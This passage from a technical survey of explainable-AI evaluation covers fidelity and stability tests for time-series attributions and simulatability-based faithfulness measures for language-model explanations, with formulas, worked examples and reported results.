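Fidelity showed no relation to stability. LIME was least stable on the sepsis log, but its fidelity there was comparable to that on the other logs. Velmurugan and colleagues attribute this to their use of the most common features from ten runs, which evens out differences between runs. They suggest doing the same in practice where time allows. The fidelity scores therefore describe a combination of ten explanations, and a user who runs LIME once may get a less faithful explanation.

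## Corrections to time-series tests of fidelity and stability, 2022 to 2026

Most early fidelity tests for time series removed only the top-ranked readings, replaced them in only one way, and averaged the results over all series. Later researchers found that each of these practices could make an explanation look better or worse than it was.

### Removing readings in both orders

A steep fall in the model's score may be due to the replacement value instead of the explanation. Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, dealt with this by bringing the degradation score, which Schulz and colleagues had introduced for images, to time series. The evaluator removes readings once in most-relevant-first order and once in least-relevant-first order. If $M_i$ and $L_i$ are the probabilities of the original class after $i$ steps in each order, then

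$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - M_i).$$

Suppose the probability falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in most-relevant-first order and to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 in least-relevant-first order. The gaps are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so the degradation score, their average, is 0.53. A reversed ranking gets a negative score. If the replacement value breaks the model, both sequences might be 0.1, 0 and 0. A test of the top-ranked readings alone would then rate the explanation excellent, but the degradation score is 0.

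A score near zero is still ambiguous because either the explanation or the replacement value could be the cause. To address this, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) fills each window of a heart recording with the window's mean, which erases the fine detail of the wave but keeps the typical shape of the signal.

Tests that change the input in only one order remain common. *Signal or noise?* applied 12 attribution methods to 90 networks that classify electrocardiograms. It measured performance as the probability that a network ranks a positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. After 30% of the input had been changed, performance was about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's ranking and 0.92 with Grad-CAM's. SmoothGrad may have found more of what the networks use. But its attributions tend to be scattered, while Grad-CAM's come in coarse blocks,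 and scattered changes could damage a smooth signal more wherever they fall.

The plain degradation score also ignores where the gap occurs. An explanation that gets the very top of its ranking right can score the same as one that is right only further down. Šimić and colleagues therefore gave early steps more weight. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, normalised this "decaying" version so that it runs from −1 to 1:

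$$\text{DDS} = \frac{\sum_{i=2}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i)}{\sum_{i=2}^{n} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^3.$$

Here $i = 1$ is the unaltered series, where there is no gap. With four removal steps, $n = 5$ and the weights are 0.512, 0.216, 0.064 and 0.008. If the only gap is 0.8, the score is 0.51 when the gap follows the first removal and 0.01 when it follows the fourth. The plain score is 0.2 in both cases.

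An average can also hide that a method works very well on some series and not at all on others. The perturbation effect size is the share of series with a positive decaying score minus the share with a negative one. If 80% are positive and 15% negative, the effect size is 0.65. Šimić and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the decaying score and the effect size the Consistency-Magnitude-Index. A decaying score of 0.3 and an effect size of 0.9 give an index of 0.45.

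The index uses absolute values, so a method that consistently ranks readings in reverse order scores as high as one that ranks them correctly. Šimić and colleagues reason that such a method still separates relevant readings from irrelevant ones, and that a user can reverse its ranking. But the heatmap would badly mislead a user who doesn't know the ranking is reversed, so researchers need to report the signs alongside the index.

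### Training the model on damaged series

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, addressed off-distribution inputs by training each network on series containing random blocks of noise. For each batch, they drew the share of the series covered by noise from between 0 and 80% and the block length from between 1 and 7 time steps. When they tested an explanation, they replaced readings with the same noise, which the network had been trained to handle.

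F-Fidelity does something similar, but it fine-tunes a copy of the model. Turbé and colleagues tested the same network they explained, so the objection to scoring a different model doesn't apply to their method. But as Šimić and colleagues point out, the method doesn't help someone who has to evaluate explanations of an existing model. The test inputs also don't exactly match the training data, because the training noise fell in short blocks at random positions, while an explanation can highlight one long stretch.

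Their main score is the area under the curve of the relative drop, $(S(X) - S(\bar X))/S(X)$, as readings with positive attributions turn into noise, highest first. $S$ is the probability of the class and $\bar X$ the damaged series. They tested six methods on three datasets:

- FordA, the engine-noise dataset.
- Electrocardiograms from 6,877 patients' recordings, some of which show a conduction fault called right bundle branch block.
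- Synthetic series with six variables, two of which contain a short burst of a sine wave. The class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60, so a network has to learn patterns in time and combine two variables. Ismail's synthetic benchmark had mostly used a simple shift in level.

Each cell below gives the area for the synthetic data, FordA and the electrocardiograms, in that order.

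| Ranking used | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.554 / 0.380 / 0.348 | 0.757 / 0.499 / 0.341 | 0.943 / 0.650 / 0.619 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 / 0.296 / 0.156 | 0.717 / 0.487 / 0.465 | 0.800 / 0.330 / 0.539 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 / 0.364 / 0.326 | 0.659 / 0.485 / 0.313 | 0.929 / 0.438 / 0.581 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 / 0.207 / 0.099 | 0.335 / 0.247 / 0.025 | 0.362 / 0.272 / 0.150 |
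| Random control | 0.302 / 0.181 / 0.088 | 0.312 / 0.214 / 0.047 | 0.407 / 0.248 / 0.156 |

Shapley sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine cases but needed the most computation. In Turbé and colleagues' figures, KernelSHAP did worse than the random control in four cases and barely better in the others, although they write that removing top-ranked readings always lowered the score more than removing random ones. KernelSHAP relies on random sampling, and a series with hundreds or thousands of readings probably needs far more samples than it usually gets.

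A second score also takes in the least-relevant-first order. If $T$ and $B$ are the areas for the top-ranked and bottom-ranked readings, it is

$$F1 = \frac{T(1-B)}{T + (1-B)}.$$

The usual harmonic mean includes a factor of 2. Without it, a perfect explanation scores 0.5 instead of 1, so values such as 0.30 are better than they look.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the sizes of the attributions match the effects of removing the readings. They compared the share of the total positive attribution removed with the share of the total drop that resulted. If removing readings with 40% of the attribution causes 60% of the drop, the ratio is 1.5 and those readings' attributions were too low. No method kept the ratio near 1, and they concluded that the values are useful mainly for ranking.

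The test is too strict for models with interactions. For $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the attributions $(3, 1, 1)$ add up to the output of 5. Removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ takes away 80% of the attribution but 100% of the output, because $x_3$ contributes nothing without $x_2$. The ratio is 1.25 even though the attributions are exact Shapley values.

### Comparing replacement values

Training on noise avoids the search for a good replacement value, but existing models still require it. Schlegel and Keim (2023) compared 16 options in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*. Nine change single points, and seven change stretches a tenth as long as the series. The new values include zero, various means, the dataset's extremes, random values, and values far outside the normal range. They replaced a growing share of readings, from the top 1% to the top 75%, until the predicted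 class changed, and counted the series whose class changed.

They used seven attribution methods and convolutional networks trained on three datasets. These are some of the counts, with the results for gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP in that order:

| Replacement | FordA (3,601 series) | FordB (3,636 series) | ElectricDevices (8,926 series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, single points | 1,744 / 2,029 / 1,743 | 1,777 / 1,614 / 1,777 | 7,227 / 5,249 / 7,944 |
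| Zero, stretches | 1,743 / 1,807 / 1,743 | 3,425 / 1,557 / 3,472 | 8,502 / 5,162 / 8,433 |
| Dataset maximum, single points | 1,743 / 1,624 / 1,743 | 1,777 / 1,444 / 1,777 | 8,627 / 5,606 / 8,906 |
| Far below normal range, stretches | 2,088 / 1,639 / 2,049 | 2,132 / 1,548 / 2,136 | 7,742 / 5,317 / 7,367 |

The best-performing method depended on how the test replaced values in the time series. On FordA, occlusion performed best when the test set single points to zero, and gradients performed best when it replaced stretches with values far below the normal range. Schlegel and Keim advised using several replacements and combining the results. They also recommended KernelSHAP when time allows and gradients otherwise.

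The recommendation of KernelSHAP is hard to accept. Very different methods and replacements produced almost exactly 1,743 changes on FordA and 1,777 on FordB, or 48.4% and 48.9% of the series respectively. In both datasets, one class makes up just under 49% of the training series. Most likely, heavy damage of any kind pushed every series into the larger class, so the count measured the size of the smaller one. Schlegel and Keim suspected something similar on FordB, concluding that the network recognises one class by a narrow range of values and assigns everything else to the other.

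KernelSHAP has a large lead on FordB only when stretches of the series are set to zero. Those stretches cover more of the series when their starting points are scattered, which gives a near-random ranking an advantage. There was no random control to reveal this. In Schlegel and Keim's results for KernelSHAP on FordB, the predictions typically changed only after a large part of the series had been removed.

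Šimić and colleagues found no sign that KernelSHAP works on FordA. They tested 12 attribution methods with 23 ways of filling the removed regions, on five datasets and five kinds of network, using both removal orders. For a ResNet on FordA, when each removed region was filled with the value just before it, occlusion scored 0.45 on the Consistency-Magnitude-Index, integrated gradients 0.22 and gradients 0.11. Random attributions scored 0.009, KernelSHAP 0.005 and LIME 0.000.

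On average, the best replacements were zero, the series mean, and a Laplace filter, which exaggerates differences between neighbouring points. These datasets are standardised, so zero and the series mean are practically the same. Smoothing did about as badly as replacing points with values a hundred times larger than any in the series. It removes noise but leaves the trend, which may be what the model uses.

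The best choice for a particular case was harder to predict. On one dataset of fetal heart recordings, it depended on the network:

| Network | Best replacement | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | Zero or series mean | 0.72 |
| ResNet (convolutional) | Copy of the stretch to the left | 0.81 |
| LSTM | Copy of points on both sides | 0.77 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Half original, half random noise | 0.83 |
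| Vision transformer | Zero or series mean | 0.77 |

Šimić and colleagues infer that the right replacement values depend on what the model has learned as well as on the data. If so, even perfectly realistic values could fail to remove the information a given model relies on.

Their solution is to rank the explainers under several replacements and average the ranks, weighting each replacement by the square of the highest index any explainer reached under it. In their example, the best explainer reached 0.049 with random noise and 0.451 with the series mean, so the ranking from the series mean counted about 84 times as much. This keeps a useless replacement from having much effect on the result. However, it also gives the most weight to the replacement that produces the highest index for any explainer, which may favor occlusion because occlusion itself works by replacing values.

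### Ranking explainers with several classifiers

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, averaged over classifiers as well as replacements. Their program, AMEE, recommends an explainer for a dataset in five steps:

1. Train up to five different classifiers, the "referees", on the original data and drop the less accurate ones.
2. For each explanation method, replace the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of each test series, using four kinds of replacement.
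3. Record every referee's accuracy at each level and take the area under the curve. A small area means that accuracy fell early.
4. For each pair of referee and replacement, rescale the areas so that the best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
5. Average these values for each method, rescale the averages in the same way, and subtract them from 1. The result is the method's explanation power.

Suppose three methods have areas of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 with one referee and 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 with another. The rescaled values are 0, 0.33 and 1 for the first referee and 0, 0.50 and 1 for the second. The methods' explanation powers are 1, 0.58 and 0. Some method always gets 1, even if all of them are poor, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend including a random explanation in every comparison.

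The first test of AMEE used ten synthetic datasets with known signals. AMEE ranked the true attribution first on nine of them and random attributions last on all ten. On the hardest dataset, the true attribution would have ranked sixth under some replacement methods used alone, and second if AMEE had used a single referee.

Agreement was weaker for real explanations. On the same dataset, integrated gradients had an explanation power of 0.67, but its overlap with the true signal was only 0.20, compared with 0.21 for random attributions and 1 for a perfect match. The overlap score counts only readings whose rescaled attribution exceeds 0.5, so it may be too low for a method that spreads its attributions unevenly over the right readings.

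SHAP applied to the ROCKET classifier ranked first on seven of 15 real datasets, and SHAP applied to another classifier, MrSEQL, ranked first on four. Recordings of people jumping, in which experts had identified the part of the movement that matters, support using several referee classifiers. All five referees were at least 92% accurate, but the random explanation ranked best under one of them, a ResNet. When all five were combined, the random explanation's explanation power dropped to 0.24.

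Nguyen and colleagues' score measures how informative an explanation is about a dataset, not how faithful it is to one model. Most of the referees are different models from the one explained, so the main objection to retraining after removal also applies here. For example, MrSEQL can produce a heatmap directly from its own weights, and this heatmap should be a fairly faithful account of what MrSEQL does. Yet its average explanation power on the real datasets was 0.31, below the random explanation's 0.37, evidently because other classifiers rely on other parts of the series.

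### Scores that differ between classes

The near-constant counts on FordA and FordB suggested that a replacement might work for only one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. If a classifier associates flat stretches near zero with class 0, replacing readings with zeros removes evidence for the correct class from a class 1 series but adds it to a class 0 series. The prediction for the class 0 series therefore does not change, whichever readings the evaluator replaces. Using both removal orders doesn't help, because neither curve falls and the degradation score is zero however good the explanation is.

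To make such cases visible, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score:

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \alpha\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0\right|.$$

$\overline{\text{DS}}_1$ and $\overline{\text{DS}}_0$ are the averages for the two classes, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the overall average is a respectable 0.5, but with $\alpha = 1$ the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. With more than two classes, $\Delta$ is half the average difference over all pairs.

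When both classes have the same number of series and $\alpha = 1$, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores, because half the sum of two numbers minus half their difference is the smaller number.

Baer and colleagues tested five attribution methods on two networks and four datasets, with 300 series from each class. The table gives the results for occlusion on InceptionTime, a convolutional network, with zero as the replacement value. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the classes were the same size.

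| Dataset | Average score | Adjusted score (worse class) | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| ElectricDevices (seven classes) | 0.269 | 0.162 | – |

On the three two-class datasets, almost all of the score came from one class. Results on ElectricDevices look better, but they are averaged over 21 pairs of classes, which can hide a failure in one pair. The replacements with the highest average scores, such as zero and the local mean, often had the largest differences between classes. Evaluators tend to choose the replacement with the highest average score, so they may favour ones that work on only one class.

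Baer and colleagues also tried constant replacement values from −2 to 2. On FordA and FordB, 0.5 often had the best adjusted score, while most negative constants had negative adjusted scores. The best constant varied with the dataset and the network, so no single constant is a safe default.

The penalty for a difference in scores between classes is the same whether the method explains one class worse or the test used an unsuitable replacement. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting the scores for each class, which are more informative than the adjusted score. They also suggest testing each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes.

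### Class differences on series with known signals

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic data to find out whether the explanations or the test caused the differences. Each series had 150 time steps of noise with one signal added at a random position. The signal was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the signal was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it was twice as long, covering 60 steps instead of 30.

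They compared the degradation score with the area under the precision-recall curve, using the signal's window as the ground-truth mask. A random ranking gets an area equal to the share of the series that the window covers, so they corrected for this:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \text{prevalence}}{1 - \text{prevalence}}.$$

If the window covers 40% of the series, an area of 0.7 becomes $(0.7 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.5$. Random rankings score about 0.

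On average across two networks and three attribution methods, the attributions matched the ground truth better for class 1, which had the stronger or longer signals, on seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was higher for class 0 on six of the eight. For example, when the classes differed in the strength of a sine wave, the match with the ground truth for Occlusion on a ResNet was 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1. The degradation scores, with zero as the replacement value, were 0.56 and 0.23.

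For individual series, the degradation score was also nearly unrelated to how well the explanation matched the signal. Rank correlations between the two measures within each dataset and class ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

The contradiction between classes comes partly from averaging over the networks. On all six datasets with pulses, waves or trends, the ResNet's average degradation score was higher for class 0. InceptionTime's was higher for class 1 on four of the six, which agrees with the ground truth. The reversal is therefore partly due to the ResNet and may not appear with other architectures.

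Neither measure can serve as the standard for the other. As with Ismail's synthetic benchmark, a model may use only part of the marked window, which Baer and colleagues acknowledge. To detect a level shift, for instance, a network needs only the points where the level changes. An explanation that highlights those two points would be faithful to the network but match little of the window, and the explanations of level shifts did tend to concentrate there. Two-class tasks in which the classes differ only in the amount of signal are also unusual, because removing part of a long or strong signal can make it look like the other class.

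Even on these very simple series, a high degradation score was a poor guide to whether an explanation had found the features that distinguish the classes in the data, although researchers often use it as one.

### Stability and consistency

Researchers first studied the stability of time-series explanations with measures borrowed from work on images. Mercier and colleagues (2022) applied sensitivity and infidelity to time series and, according to Baer and colleagues, found that no attribution method was best on every measure.

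Schlegel and Keim proposed a measure of their own in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (2023). It starts with the usual removal of highly ranked points, such as setting them to zero, and combines four conditions, which Šimić and colleagues list:

- The predicted class changes.
- The probability of the original class drops a lot.
- The explanation of the altered series differs strongly from the original explanation.
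- The altered series remains similar to the original.

Despite its name, the indicator rewards explanations that change when the prediction changes, so a constant explanation fails the third condition. Random attributions easily meet that condition, so the indicator relies on the other conditions to detect them. The similarity requirement is also useful in its own right because it penalises explanations that change the prediction only after the evaluator has corrupted most of the series, as happened with KernelSHAP on FordB.

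Šimić and colleagues object that the indicator was tested with only one replacement value, ignores the low-ranked readings, and changes a fixed share of the series at once. A score that looks suitable could again be due to the replacement value.

An average score doesn't measure whether an explainer works equally well across a dataset. Two methods can both have an average drop of 0.5, even if one produces a drop of 0.5 on every series and the other produces a drop of 1 on half of them and none on the rest. Šimić and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues extended the experiments of Turbé and colleagues by measuring the skewness and kurtosis of the whole distribution of scores. Skewness is negative when most series have large drops and a few have small ones. Kurtosis is high when most drops are close together and a few are extreme. Wei and colleagues count negative skewness and high kurtosis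 as signs of a robust explainer.

These statistics measure whether fidelity scores are consistent, not whether an explanation stays the same for similar inputs. The class effect can also distort them. If a replacement value works for only one class, half the series will have large drops and half will have none, and the explainer will look inconsistent even if it is equally faithful to the model on both classes. Computing the statistics separately for each class would show whether this had happened.

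## Scoring explanations of text classifiers and language models, 2019 to 2026

The first tests of explanations for text, like tests on images and time series, removed the parts of the input that the explanation marked as important. This stopped working once language models began to write their own explanations, because a written explanation may not mark any part of the input that an evaluator could remove.

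### Deleting or keeping a rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, introduced two measures for rationales that are now standard. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class the model predicts for a text $x$, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

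Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score drops when the evaluator deletes the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much the score drops when the evaluator keeps only the rationale, so lower is better.

Take the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and moving", and suppose that a classifier gives it a probability of 0.90 for "positive". The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

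| Rationale | Score without it | Score for it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| "superb", "moving" | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| "plot", "acting" | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

"Superb" is nearly enough for the prediction on its own, but deleting it changes little because "moving" remains. Only the second rationale does well on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because keeping only those two words also drops "drags", which counted against the prediction. A rationale that includes the whole sentence would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, so comparisons must account for length. For attributions, which rank all the words, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaged the results.

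Both measures give the model broken text, such as "The plot drags, but the acting is and", so the off-distribution objection applies here too. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the problem is worse for large language models. These models can change their answer when a comma is removed, and they sometimes refuse to answer an unnatural input. They may also keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, because they rely on what they learned in training. Comprehensiveness is then close to zero for any rationale. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this score can be correct, since an explanation that attributes the prediction to particular words is wrong if the model did not need them.

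Single words are also a poor unit for some tasks. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a model that checks a claim against evidence. Part of the support comes from the name "Rodney" appearing in both, which separate scores for the two occurrences cannot express. Deleting either occurrence removes the match, so a deletion test could credit each one with the whole effect.

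### Replacing the human predictor

A written explanation of the same prediction might be "The reviewer forgives the slow plot because the performances are so good". The words "forgives" and "performances" do not occur in the review, so researchers cannot delete them from it. Researchers therefore returned to simulatability, which works for any explanation a predictor can read. They began to use language models as the predictors to avoid the cost of experiments with people.

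In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a language model to predict another model's outputs with the help of its explanations, and checked this choice of predictor in two experiments with people. They were mainly concerned with leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives away the output. For example, "The answer is yes because the passage supports it" lets a predictor match the model's output without any information about the model's reasons.

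They first asked the predictor to guess the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeded, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then measured how much adding the explanation to the input raised the predictor's accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two gains:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

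Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on those 80 inputs and falls from 50% to 45% on the other 20. The plain gain is 31 percentage points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is $(40 - 5)/2 = 17.5$. The smaller group therefore has a disproportionate effect, since one more correct answer among the 20 would add 2.5 points to the adjusted score and only 1 to the plain gain. Leaking is also not always a fault, because an honest statement of the reasons often makes the output obvious.

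Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoided leakage by withholding explanations during the test. They trained student models to imitate the explained model, called the teacher. One student learned from the teacher's outputs alone, and another also learned from its explanations. An explanation could therefore help at test time only if the student had learned something general from it. If the first student agrees with the teacher on 80% of new inputs and the second on 84%, the explanations score 4 percentage points. Differences between attribution methods were moderately to highly consistent across kinds of student. But a student can learn from patterns that no person would notice, so the score, which measures how useful explanations are for training, may not reflect how useful they are to a reader.

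Mills and colleagues combined the two approaches in ALMANACS. They gave GPT-4 ten similar questions with the explained model's answers and explanations, then had it predict the model's answer to a new question that came without an explanation. The questions came from templates on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, and test questions included phrases that never occurred in the examples. None of the questions had an objectively correct answer, because a predictor that knows calculus, for example, can forecast a good model's answers to calculus questions even when the explanations are uninformative.

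Mills and colleagues tested two small language models with four kinds of explanation: contrasting examples, the models' own written reasons, attention weights (which show how strongly a network links each word to the others) and integrated gradients. Averaged over all topics, none of them helped GPT-4 predict the models' behavior better than it did with no explanation. GPT-4 did predict better with explanations that Mills and colleagues knew to be true, so it could use a good explanation.

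### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether readers can use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to other questions the explanation suggests. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

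"Do Models Explain Themselves?" (Chen et al., 2023) introduced counterfactual simulatability, which measures how well an explanation lets a reader infer the model's answers to follow-up questions. It has two scores. Precision is the share of follow-up questions on which the inferred answer matches the model's actual answer, counting only questions for which the explanation allows an inference. Generality is how varied those questions are, calculated as 1 minus their average similarity to one another. The explanation "All birds can fly" covers many different birds, so its generality is high, but every bird that the model correctly says cannot fly lowers its precision. "Golden eagles can fly" would have high precision and very low generality.

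Chen and colleagues found that explanations from the models they tested, including GPT-4, had low precision. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make the explanations more accurate.

A precision score can still come from the evaluator's own knowledge. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) scored explanations of classifiers trained on the familiar diabetes, credit and COMPAS tabular datasets. An evaluator model read each explanation, proposed edits to the input and predicted whether each edit would raise or lower the classifier's score. The best result was 0.74, where chance is 0.5, for explanations that a language model wrote without using any tool to examine the classifier.

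Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. On COMPAS, where that feature was the number of prior crimes, the score of the model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The model's explanations had apparently described what usually predicts reoffending, which happened to match the first classifier. Because retraining may have changed the classifiers in other ways and each dataset had only 12 queries, they treat the result as a diagnostic.

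They also used Crafter, a survival game, where three game-playing programs had learned different priorities, such as collecting diamonds or avoiding fights. General knowledge of the game is of little use in explaining their behavior. The model without tools scored 0.14, and a system that tested each claim on the game-playing program before including it scored 0.46. Qwen3-32B, the language model that wrote both sets of explanations, also rated them and gave both sets 0.97 or higher for fluency and relevance.

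The test questions come from the explanation being scored, so an explanation with weaker claims gets easier questions. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with a measure of how informative the explanation is.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared it with accuracy without one, as Hase and Bansal had done with people, and used the same test questions in both conditions. A predictor sees a question, a language model's answer and a related question, and guesses how that model will answer the related question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise still possible:

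$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of the 30 points available, or 0.30. A rise from 90% to 93% also scores 0.30. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. The score becomes unstable when accuracy is already high. At 95%, one percentage point of noise changes it by 0.20.

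#### Choosing the related questions

The related question largely determines what the test measures, and Mayne and colleagues criticise how earlier tests chose it. Some tests changed only one factor at a time, so they missed how factors combine. Others inserted random words or let a language model edit freely, which produced irrelevant or impossible questions. For example, one automatic method changed a breast cancer patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but still recorded that her menopause had come at or after 40.

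The third problem is that an explanation may lack the information needed to predict a model's answers to questions distant from the original one. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. This isn't enough to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

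Mayne and colleagues took their related questions from six tables of real data, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. They sorted numerical entries into ranges and turned each row into a short description with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The related question came from another row that differed in at most two features, so its combination of features had occurred in the data. They balanced the correct answers among these neighbouring rows. A seventh dataset contained dilemmas for self-driving cars, which they varied by changing the number of each kind of person involved.

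In a separate check on one model, the gain shrank as more features could differ. An explanation of one case is most informative about the cases most similar to it, so two scores are comparable only if the questions differ by the same amount in both tests.

#### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets, and averaged the results over five predictor models. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. The table below shows six of the 18 models. Its last column gives the share of explanations with which all five predictors were wrong.

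| Model explained | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest average gain, 36.5%. Gains also differed widely between subjects. The gain was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

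The gain from explanations also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 percentage points, and the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12. Normalised gains, calculated from the reported accuracies, still differ. They are about 0.23 to 0.24 for the stronger pair and 0.33 to 0.36 for the others, although the stronger pair made predictions for a smaller sample.

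Much of the improvement came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changed answers when they had no explanation. When a model's answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. If answers stayed the same on 60% of the pairs, this correction alone would account for about 10 of the 10.9 points of accuracy that gpt-oss-20b gained. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations, though a warning to expect fewer changes might have achieved some of it.

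### Explanations written by other models

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference, percentage points |
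|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was better than one from another model, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own reasons that an outside observer lacks. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, and Sonnet stressed her low pay for someone with a degree. When the related question said she had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's explanation, and were wrong when they had the other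 model's.

The differences are consistent but small. Between 88% and 95% of each gain remained when the explanation came from a model in another family. A gain of 35% is therefore mostly evidence of knowledge the models share, with only a few points reflecting self-knowledge. The explanations could still be faithful, since models trained on similar text may judge patients and employees by similar criteria, and one model's reasons could then be true of another.

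### Misleading explanations and varying outputs

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong when given it. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between carrying on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It carried on, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

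"Misleading" is a little too strong for the whole group, because the definition does not require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. Some of these pairs may have been hard to predict even without it.

Mayne and colleagues think the models fail mostly because they struggle to put into words how they use features that are relevant to the task. In the income questions, a change in education made a highly misleading explanation 1.6 times as likely, and in the cancer questions, a change in radiation therapy made one 1.83 times as likely. Changes of race, sex or age in the income questions made one no more likely, which is evidence against the models concealing social bias.

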